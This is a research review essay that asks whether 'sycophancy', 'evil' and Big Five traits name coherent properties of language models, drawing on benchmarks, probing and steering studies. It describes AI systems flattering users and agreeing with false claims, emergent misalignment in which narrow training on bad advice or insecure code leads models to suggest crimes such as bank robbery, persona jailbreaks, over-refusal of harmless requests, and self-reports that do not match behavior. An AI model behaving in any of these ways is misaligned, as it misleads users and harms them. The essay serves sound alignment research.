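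*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, covers personal advice. A judge model checks each reply for emotional validation, indirect language, suggestions that wouldn't change the user's situation, and acceptance of the user's framing. The benchmark also tests whether models excuse people whom readers of a Reddit forum judged to be in the wrong. Models did all of this far more than people did. For example, they offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers.

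Ye and colleagues attribute the conflict to the benchmarks measuring different behaviors. They clearly do, but they also tested different models. Fanous and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Cheng and colleagues used the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cheng and colleagues write as if Flash had ranked highest on SycEval, although it wasn't one of the three models tested there. The reversal could therefore come from the behavior, the model or both.

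The SycEval ranking is also fragile. About three-quarters of the answers that models changed moved towards the correct answer. *SycEval* counts these changes as "progressive" sycophancy, and they make up 43.52% of all cases. A model could therefore rank as the most sycophantic by making more mistakes at first and then accepting valid corrections. Gemini and ChatGPT differ by less than 6 percentage points, and changing the grader can shift the results by more than that. In a replication with a newer model, *FIGS* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o grader flagged 93 of 400 items as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40 on identical answers. Only 29 items were flagged by both graders. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, reports that moving an instruction about output format changes how often models give in, and that template details like this can determine which model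 looks worse.

A more recent ranking shows that sycophancy results for "Gemini" mean little without a version number. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) measures how strongly models validate users, which is closer to what ELEPHANT measures than to what SycEval does. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic models in the ranking, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least.

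### The same models on three benchmarks

A fair comparison needs the same models on every benchmark. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. On SycEval, they counted only changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one. They also used ELEPHANT and an older test in which users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask which of two opinions the model supports.

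Each cell below gives the sycophancy score, in percent, for the base model, then after instruction tuning (training on example conversations), then for the finished model:

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9, 53.4, 42.6 | 78.4, 60.5, 67.9 | 59.0, 50.9, 45.7 |
| Opinions | 71.4, 91.8, 91.7 | 71.6, 79.6, 93.5 | 72.1, 84.8, 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 41.2, 76.6, 74.5 | 52.9, 83.9, 86.8 | 47.5, 74.5, 74.0 |

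Instruction tuning made all three models less likely to give in on SycEval but more sycophantic on the other two benchmarks. If one tendency controlled all these scores, they should have moved in the same direction. This is fairly strong evidence against using any one of these benchmarks to measure sycophancy in general.

This evidence isn't decisive. A base model hasn't yet been trained as an assistant, so it may drop a correct answer because it has trouble following the conversation, and Yang and colleagues had to filter out incoherent replies. Learning to converse could then lower the model's SycEval score for reasons that have little to do with deference.

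Sycophancy looks more like one trait in the later stages of training. Between instruction tuning and the finished model, all three scores rose for OLMo and all three fell for SmolLM3, though one fell by only 0.1 points. OLMo also finished highest on SycEval and ELEPHANT and tied for highest on opinions. With three models this could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if the behaviors shared some causes.

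In every comparison in the table, the instruction-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained ones, without any training on human preferences. Yet 88.7% of the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey agreed that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy.

### What people notice in a chatbot

Another way to look for a single trait is to have people read a chatbot's replies and judge the chatbot. If those who find it flattering also find it too agreeable and too eager, one impression may underlie all three judgments. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, tested this with 877 people in three studies. Each person read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated statements about the chatbot.

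The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. They started with 30 statements and kept eight, in three groups:

- **Uncritical Agreement.** The chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and did not disagree or question assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness.** It flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
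- **Excitement.** It seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user.

A model with three correlated factors fit the ratings much better than a one-factor model. But a general factor accounted for about 70% of the variance in total scores in the second study and 61% in the third. Rehani and colleagues conclude that sycophancy has distinct parts with a common core.

The common core is partly a result of the choice of chatbots. In the second and third studies, the "high sycophancy" chatbot had instructions to be agreeable and flattering, and the "low sycophancy" one had instructions to challenge the user. Agreement and flattery therefore varied together by design, which is a form of aliasing.

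We can estimate the size of this effect from the published averages. Suppose the two groups were equal in size, and agreement and obsequiousness were unrelated among chatbots with the same instructions. The instructions alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.50 in the second study and 0.30 in the third. The actual correlations were 0.61 and 0.49. To account for the difference, ratings of chatbots with the same instructions must have correlated at roughly 0.2 to 0.3. This is some support for a common core, but a much smaller one than the overall correlations suggest. Part of the remaining correlation may come from readers who disliked a chatbot and marked it down on everything.

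The parts also relate differently to trust. People who rated a chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while people who rated it as more excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). The total score adds the two together, so it had almost no relationship with trust.

Judge models seem to blur these distinctions. Rehani and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash apply the scale to all 838 conversations in the pool that the human studies sampled from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge models rated the sycophantic chatbot about 2 points higher than the challenging one for excitement, while people rated it only about 0.4 points higher. The models may have classified the chatbot as sycophantic and then rated it higher on every statement. If so, sycophancy will look more like one trait in studies that rely on judge models than in studies that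 use human raters.

### Two kinds of agreement inside the model

Behavior can vary together for many reasons, so the shared-cause and intervention tests need a look inside the model. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, carried out the most thorough study of this kind. They define their behaviors using the user's claim, the model's answer and the correct answer:

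- **Sycophantic agreement.** The model repeats the user's claim, and the claim is false.
- **Genuine agreement.** The model repeats the user's claim, and the claim is true.
- **Sycophantic praise.** The reply contains exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is true.

For example, if a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model answers 5, the reply is sycophantic agreement. If the reply also calls the user brilliant, it is sycophantic praise too.

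The researchers built nine datasets from arithmetic and simple facts. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly, meaning that it gave the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one and produced it in at least 40 of 50 attempts. Without steering, the model almost never agreed with a false claim on these questions, so the sycophantic replies in the data are scripted, and the model's activations show how it processes such a reply rather than how it comes to write one.

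For each behavior, Vennemeyer and colleagues built a vector by contrasting activations at the end of replies that showed the behavior with those at the end of all other replies. They then compared the main directions across the nine datasets. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose part of the way back from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer.

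The probes' accuracy follows the same pattern. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, they correctly labeled 5,763 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements and labeled most of the rest as genuine agreement. In the late layers, they labeled 9,251 correctly. The overall geometry was similar in GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B.

Steering gave equally selective results. This table shows how much each vector changed its own behavior, and the most it changed either of the other two, in percentage points averaged over layers:

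| Vector | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (other: 1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The selectivity remained when the researchers removed the other two behaviors' directions from the activations before steering.

The effects were much smaller on harder questions. One test used common misconceptions, such as the claim that there is a secret military base under Denver's airport, without checking what the model knew. Qwen3-30B agreed with 49.8% of the false claims, and strong steering moved this rate only between 45.3% and 52.7%. In longer conversations, the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, while the genuine-agreement vector had almost no effect on when it gave in. But the two vectors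 increased the number of times the model changed sides by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

### Is the probe reading truth?

The two kinds of agreement differ by definition in whether the claim is true, so a probe that separates them could be detecting whether the claim is true. Models represent that whether or not they are being sycophantic.

The design rules out the simplest version of this objection, because the data also include replies that disagree with the user, some correctly and some incorrectly. If the directions measured only truth, one would point towards false answers and the other towards true ones, and their cosine would be −1. A pure truth probe also couldn't distinguish sycophantic agreement from a wrong answer that contradicts the user. If all four kinds of reply were equally common, its AUROC for sycophantic agreement would be about 0.83, but the actual probes exceeded 0.97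 in the middle layers. The knowledge filter also makes ignorance an unlikely explanation.

The design doesn't rule out a combination of truth and agreement. Suppose the model represents just two things, whether the reply agrees with the user and whether the answer is true, and that the truth feature has size s:

| Reply | Agreement | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Genuine agreement | 1 | s |
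| Correct disagreement | 0 | s |
| Incorrect disagreement | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of each, subtracting the average of the other three rows gives a direction proportional to (1, −s) for sycophantic agreement and (1, s) for genuine agreement. Their cosine is

(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

If the early layers represent agreement but barely represent truth (s = 0.07), the cosine is 0.99. If truth is nearly as prominent as agreement by layer 25 (s = 0.93), the cosine is 0.07. Vennemeyer and colleagues found these two cosines, and the calculation produces them without any reference to sycophancy itself.

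The selective effect of steering follows too. With s = 1, steering towards sycophantic agreement adds (1, −1), which favors replies that agree and replies that are false. When the user's claim is false, repeating it gains 1 and the correct answer loses 1, so the model agrees more often. When the claim is true, repeating it gains 1 for agreement and loses 1 for truth, and a wrong answer is unaffected, so the rate of genuine agreement doesn't change.

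More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, because the averages of four groups can differ along only three independent directions. Agreement, the truth of the answer and the truth of the user's claim can account for all three, so the method can't isolate anything specific to sycophancy. One solution would be to change the source of the false claim. If a model repeats that 18 − 12 = 5 after reading it in a textbook, the reply is just as false and agrees just as much with the claim, but it doesn't defer to the user. A direction that separated this reply from the sycophantic one would be better evidence of a distinct mechanism.

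The result is still useful for steering, since a developer would want to reduce agreement with false claims without reducing agreement with true ones. But genuine agreement isn't sycophancy, so separating it from sycophantic agreement helps show what a probe measures, not whether sycophancy has several parts. Comparing sycophantic agreement with praise is more relevant to that question.

### Praise without agreement

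The praise experiment is a reasonable test of a shared cause. The researchers varied praise and agreement independently, so the praise vector can't include agreement merely because the two occurred together. A "please the user" feature that was active during both would still appear in both vectors and raise their cosine. A cosine below 0.2 makes a substantial shared feature unlikely in these models.

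The controls also make it unlikely that the probe simply detects remarks about the user or the question. Some replies contain neutral or negated remarks, such as "That's a passable question" and "You are not exceptional", which the researchers didn't count as praise. To make the praise plainly excessive, they gave users identities such as a mathematics professor at Caltech, who shouldn't need praise over a problem as simple as 18 − 12.

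The scripted replies are a bigger limitation. A model may process scripted flattery and scripted false agreement differently, yet produce both for the same reason when it writes its own replies. The steering experiment only partly addresses this. The researchers measured praise by having the model complete "you are ..." with an adjective, which isn't much like deciding whether to compliment someone in the middle of an answer.

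More natural replies do suggest that praise has its own triggers. In a later study, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured praise relative to the situation:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted

with negative values set to zero. The amount warranted depends on how good the user's contribution is compared with what one would expect from that user, so a five-year-old deserves more praise for a correct sum than an engineer does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but in only 1.3% of those about economics and 0.3% of those about chemistry. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning.

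A benchmark of factual questions would therefore miss most of this behavior. Metrics from earlier work on social sycophancy detected excessive praise less reliably than the new measure, with an AUROC of 0.763 compared with 0.919. The study didn't measure whether the models that praised most also gave in most to false claims, which is what the covariation test requires.

### A "sycophancy" vector that reduces agreement with the truth

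Most developers who steer against sycophancy don't separate the two kinds of agreement. Buchan (2026) showed how this can go wrong in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. He built a vector for Llama 3 8B from the difference between replies that disagreed with the user and ones that agreed. He then tested both sides of each topic. For example, he told the model that cats are better than dogs and, in a separate conversation, told it the opposite. He classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time.

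Steering reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, but it also made the model less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. For true statements that the model had accepted about as often as the sycophantic ones, agreement fell by 14%. Testing only false statements would not have revealed this effect, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

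This fits well with Vennemeyer and colleagues' results. In the coordinates used above, a vector made from all agreements and all disagreements is close to (1, 0), so subtracting it lowers both true and false agreement. Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, and in Vennemeyer and colleagues' models the two kinds of agreement are hard to tell apart in the early layers.

Buchan also found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, and he concluded that the model distinguishes the two internally. A difference in topic could explain this finding just as well. His sycophantic cases were mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, and his factual ones were about science and history, so the activations might differ even if the model agreed for the same reason in both. Comparing the two sets of cases with random splits of the data doesn't remove this difference.

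The model's agreement depended heavily on how the question was worded. In his main experiment, the prompt told the model that it was a friend in a casual conversation who should give its "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis", and it introduced the user's view with "I think". The model then agreed with 93% of the statements on sycophantic topics. It agreed with only 5% when a neutral prompt stated the view and asked whether the model agreed, and with 2% when the prompt told it to answer as an expert.

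The neutral prompt also removed the user, since a bare statement that cats are better than dogs isn't anybody's opinion. But the expert prompt attributed the view to a user and had an even lower rate, so removing the user can't fully explain the drop. The instruction not to give a balanced analysis may matter more, because a balanced answer would disagree with both "tea is better" and "coffee is better". Some of the 93% could therefore be obedience to the prompt rather than deference to the user's opinion.

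Whatever the reason, reporting either 93% or 5% as this model's level of sycophancy on these topics would be misleading. The side effects of steering also varied with the framing. Steering reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% under the neutral framing, but by only 3% under the casual one. A developer who tested the vector in casual conversation would have thought it much safer than it was.

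Buchan's definition of sycophancy hardly overlaps with Vennemeyer and colleagues'. Vennemeyer and colleagues require a false claim that the model knows to be false, which excludes questions of preference, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Buchan's clearest cases are questions with no correct answer, so the model can be sycophantic without stating a falsehood. One vector could therefore reduce sycophancy by one definition and have no effect by the other.

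### Do motives leave different traces?

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose three modes of sycophancy, based on apparent motive: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They wrote a persona for each mode and a neutral fourth. Using these personas, they had Gemma 2 9B respond to 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager who wants approval for a misleading report.

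They report that the modes look similar in text but can be told apart from the model's activations. A judge model that saw only the replies identified the persona 57.8% of the time, while a linear probe on the activations was 100% accurate from layer 14 onward.

The replies differ more than this suggests. The judge had to choose among five personas, including a neutral and an anti-sycophantic one, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. It recognized 72% of the approval-seeking replies but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones, most of which it mistook for one of the other two sycophantic modes.

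The comparison also puts the judge at a disadvantage. Jain and colleagues took the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The prompt included a paragraph, written by the experimenters, describing someone who is "socially savvy, energetic, and highly adaptable" or "highly risk-averse, cautious, and conflict-sensitive". The situations were the same for every persona, so this paragraph was the only difference between the modes, and a probe could achieve perfect accuracy by recognizing which paragraph was in the prompt.

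They anticipated the objection and ran a check without personas, using 80 new scenarios to supply the pressure instead. A new probe separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of scenario. Warmth was paired with a vulnerable person who wanted reassurance, approval-seeking with a chance of promotion or status, and conflict avoidance with someone hostile. The probe might have been distinguishing these situations, which it could have done even if the model had then disagreed with everyone.

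Better evidence is that a probe trained on the personas worked to some extent on the new scenarios. At first its accuracy was mostly near the 33% expected by chance. When the researchers standardized the two sets of activations separately, accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, so the probe hadn't just memorized the persona prompts. It may still have been detecting the mood that each persona shares with its scenarios, since both the cautious persona and the hostile scenarios are full of social threat. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text rather than anything like a motive.

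Their other measurements suggest that the modes have a lot in common. Compared with the neutral persona, the three modes shifted the activations in similar directions, with cosines of 0.63 to 0.87. Removing the directions associated with a mode changed the model's next-token predictions less than 7% as much as removing the whole layer did. But all three prompts describe someone who readily gives in, so the wording could explain the overlap as easily as it could explain the differences.

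A fourth and fifth persona would help settle this: a warm person who always says what she thinks, and an anxious person who disagrees anyway. If the probe put them in the "warm" and "conflict-avoiding" groups, it would be detecting warmth and anxiety, whether or not the person is sycophantic.

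## Do "evil" and the human personality traits fit language models?

"Evil" is usually defined too narrowly, unlike "sycophancy," which researchers apply to too many behaviors. The usual definition requires hatred and pleasure in suffering, which much harmful conduct doesn't involve. Even so, "evil" has better evidence than most trait words, because training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others. This broader misbehavior looks more like a set of bad characters than like malice. The evidence for the Big Five personality traits is weaker. Models seem to represent these traits when they portray people, but it is much less clear that the traits describe the models themselves.

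### What "evil" leaves out

To see which kinds of evil their prompts brought out, Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the answers used to build their "evil" vectors by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, attacks by people whose pride is wounded, harm in the name of ideals, and sadism, or harm for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare at every stage of training, which they attribute partly to the prompts. Sadism became more common early in training.

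All four roots involve harm that someone chooses to do. An assistant that guesses at a drug dose is negligent, and one that notices a safety defect but doesn't mention it because nobody asked is indifferent. One that politely talks a lonely user out of seeing her friends may do more harm than either. None of these behaviors requires hatred, and all three seem more likely in a commercial chatbot than a wish to torment humanity.

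In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi define evil more broadly, as pursuing harmful, deceptive or malicious outcomes when given the opportunity. This covers a polite fraudster but still not a negligent assistant. A model at the bottom of their scale declines harmful framings and puts the user's safety first, so their "evil" vector may also contain the difference between complying and refusing.

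### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

The best case that "evil" names something real comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

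The training test is meant to detect this kind of spread, which also works in reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, left the model with a misalignment score of 0.5%.

Two further experiments make simpler explanations less likely. In one, a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the training probably didn't just undo GPT-4o's safety training. In the other, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini, to test whether the misalignment came from copying a malicious tone in training examples written by another model. This model wrote its own answers and received only a numerical reward for wrong ones. It became misaligned too, and its reasoning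 sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for a cause inside GPT-4o. The "toxic persona" feature, as they call it, controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its change in activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. The activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers on the usual test.

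Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. For each model, they compared a version trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice on the same subject, which removes changes due to the subject alone. In Gemma 3 27B, a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

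They also steered with random features from the same pool of most-changed features. In the three models they report, the best setting for a random feature gave 0.06% to 0.20% misaligned answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by description. So misalignment isn't a side effect of steering with just any feature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites supporting research. Some studies found converging directions for misalignment, and one suggests that broad misalignment can be easier for a model to learn than a narrow fault.

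"Evil" therefore does fairly well on the shared-cause, intervention and training tests, provided that what these studies found is evil.

### Malice or a villain?

The toxic persona feature activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Steering GPT-4o with this feature makes the model sound like a comic-book villain.

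Wang and colleagues list nine other features that strongly control misalignment. Six involve sarcasm, satire or something similar, such as scathing reviews, and three involve fiction or first-person narrative. A character who sarcastically recommends terrible ideas fits training data full of terrible advice well, though few people would define evil as sarcasm.

The features also produced different kinds of harm. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while a satire feature did increase falsehoods. The kind of misbehavior also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature.

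Wang and colleagues compared models trained on obviously wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, with models trained on advice whose errors were hard to spot. Obvious errors tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtle errors tended to activate a feature for understatement, whose associated words include "casually" and "harmless". The subtle errors also caused slightly more misalignment. A probe built from examples of open malice could therefore miss models that do harm quietly, though the study did not test an "evil" vector on these models.

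The rubric affects this comparison. Wang and colleagues counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of these answers. If a rubric counted a joke about enslaving humanity as evil, obviously wrong advice might appear to be the more dangerous training data.

Vetter and colleagues also found several forms of misalignment. On the same prompt, one feature in Gemma 2 9B led the model to demand universal worship, another to set strict rules for men and women, and a third to call for mass mobilization. They see a common theme of power and control in most of the features that caused misalignment. But only 25 of the 126 features they selected did so, which makes a sinister description a poor guide to what a particular feature does.

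Turning up features that bad training had suppressed worked about as well as turning down the harmful ones. These are the results for models trained on bad medical advice:

| Model | Feature turned up | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

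If polite uncertainty can remove "evil", the model may have lost its usual assistant character as much as it gained malice. This would fit the finding in *The Assistant Axis* that personas differ mainly in their distance from that character. The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, may also have rated the same bad advice more favorably once it sounded more tentative.

To see where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated them most. They found villains, domination and abuse, but also a lot of ordinary sarcasm. Training on these human-written documents produced little misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini turned the same material into questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers. Similar pairs based on random documents gave 4.0% in the same model,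 so the villainous content mattered, but so did the format or the machine-written style.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model already learned the villain character in its original training, and that the question-and-answer format ties that character to the assistant's role. I find this plausible, but they didn't test human-written questions and answers, so they can't separate the effect of the format from that of the style.

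### Is it only role-play?

If emergent misalignment were simply the model playing a villain, a model with an "evil" system prompt should behave the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the two by correlating, for each model, how evil the answers are with how far the questions are from the training data. A negative correlation means the model gives more evil answers to questions that resemble the training data.

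| How the model became evil | Qwen3.5-27B | Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | −0.745 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | −0.082 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | +0.429 |

The paper concludes that a general evil persona doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment. The averages support this, but Olmo is an exception, since the evil prompt gave almost the same correlation as narrow training. The test also can't rule out a persona whose strength varies from question to question. If questions like those in the training data evoke the persona more strongly, the correlation will be negative even though the model has only one evil persona. The result is better evidence against a persona that stays active on every question.

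A second comparison uses truth probes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that training a model to play characters such as Darwin or Thucydides left the direction for truth almost unchanged, with a cosine of about 0.97. Emergent misalignment changed it much more, with a cosine of about 0.58. Emergent misalignment still had the deeper effect when both kinds of model had the same amount of training, and the paper concludes that it partly changes the model's view of the world.

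But Darwin is not a malicious character. If the misaligned models were trained on false advice, as is common in this research, that alone might change a direction that represents truth, whether or not the models became evil. A fairer control would be a model trained to play a malicious character who gets the facts right.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad behavior. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some rated themselves as misaligned and others identified as aligned. This counts against the idea that misaligned models share a single villain persona that recognizes itself as one. It isn't decisive, because a model with such a persona may lie, and because models' descriptions of themselves are generally a poor guide to their behavior, as the personality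 research below shows.

Prompted evil and emergent misalignment probably overlap but are not the same, since the toxic persona feature is active in both misaligned models and persona jailbreaks. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that vague concepts and weak causal tests lead researchers to read too much into such results. The warning applies especially to "evil" because the word is used for the villain in the prompt, the feature and the bad advice.

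### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

Zeng and colleagues audited how 53 traits behave in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then with it, and they put the trait in one of three classes:

- **Natural.** The model scores at least 70 without steering, and strong steering adds at most 10 points.
- **Steerable.** The model scores below 70 without steering, and steering adds at least 10 points.
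- **Intractable.** The model scores below 70 and steering adds at most 10 points, or the usual recipe gives no usable vector.

The table gives the number of natural, steerable and intractable traits in that order:

| Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner (17) | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General character (19) | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4, and "evil" |
| Primary teacher's manner (8) | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
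| Work as an agent (9) | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

The general traits include "evil" and the Big Five. Most of them were easy to steer in Qwen, but several of the same personality directions were hard to steer in gpt-oss-20b. A trait word can therefore work well as a control in one model and badly in another. The two models come from different companies and differ in size, so we can't identify the cause from this audit.

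Zeng and colleagues conclude that models' defaults follow the norms of their training and that steering mostly brings out departures from those norms. This conclusion has some support. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the therapist traits desirable, including all six that were natural in both models.

The second half of the conclusion partly reflects the upper limit of the scale. A trait that starts at 95 can't rise by more than 5 points, so it will count as natural however much the vector affects the model. Steering in the opposite direction would show whether the model can lose the trait, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically. They also didn't use random vectors as controls, and gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the models tested.

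The labels also depend on the questions. "Humorous" is among the most natural traits of gpt-oss-20b, and one of the questions for it is "Tell me a joke." A model that follows this instruction will score high on humor even if it is otherwise solemn. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards humor lowered its humor score by 27 points on average, so the vector for at least one trait with a familiar name didn't work as intended.

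### When a model refuses to be evil

The method did not work for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because it requires subtracting good answers from evil ones, and the model refused to write any evil answers when its system prompt contained the word "evil".

The model may still have such a direction. Zeng and colleagues built a vector in a modified version of gpt-oss-20b that puts finishing a task above honesty and consent. Adding the vector to the original model raised its average evil score to as high as 62, with a standard deviation of 44. If every answer had scored either 0 or 100 with the same average, the standard deviation would have been 49, so in most answers the model seems to have either fully played a villain or not played one at all. When it still refused, it often did so in its written reasoning, after identifying that it was heading towards something harmful.

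The original failure is therefore better evidence about safety training and the word "evil" than about the trait itself. A character description that avoids the word, like that of Alex in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study, might also have produced usable answers from gpt-oss-20b. If so, a change of wording alone would have made an intractable trait steerable.

### Real styles without good vectors

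Safety training can't explain every failure. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) applied the persona-vector method to 36 harmless writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Bullet points, capital letters and a formal tone worked well in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the least effective in both, even with the layer and strength tuned for each style. Emojis worked very well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

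Rhyme is real and people can define it, but a steering vector for it may still fail because rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line, while steering adds the same vector at every token. A failed vector is therefore weak evidence that a trait word is meaningless, because the trait may be one that adding a constant vector can't produce.

Whether a vector works may also depend on the task. Subbiah and colleagues built their vectors using short questions, and many styles became weaker when they moved to summaries and emails. Writing in the second person transferred badly in both models, while the style of a tweet became much stronger. They also changed the judge and its scale, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

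### Five factors from 25 models

Researchers can look for behaviors that vary together and name the groups afterwards, instead of starting with a trait word. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) did this with a questionnaire. Contreras wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. In 240 of the items, models rated how well a statement described them. Factor analysis of those items produced five groups.

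He then compared the models' descriptions of themselves with their behavior. The models answered 20 ordinary prompts designed to bring out the five factors, and 151 people and three judge models rated the answers. The last two columns show correlations across the 25 models:

| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and people | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
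| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses unclear requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings. Unreliable ratings can't fully explain this, because people agreed much more with the judge models than with the self-reports. The clearest case is guardedness, where people could tell which models were cautious but the self-reports didn't identify them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

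With 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so even the one apparent success is uncertain. The average correlation is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

Contreras found the gap with items that describe chatbots, which makes human trait words a less convincing explanation for the similar gap that earlier studies found with human questionnaires. Wording also affected his results. When he asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models ranked in a completely different order, with an average correlation of −0.07 between the two formats.

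Contreras also gave the models a Big Five questionnaire and concludes that his factors are distinct from the human ones, because none of the 25 correlations between the two sets was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But with 25 models and 25 tests, the largest correlation needed to reach about 0.59 to be significant, and it was 0.53. Some of his factors could therefore overlap considerably with the Big Five without the study detecting it.

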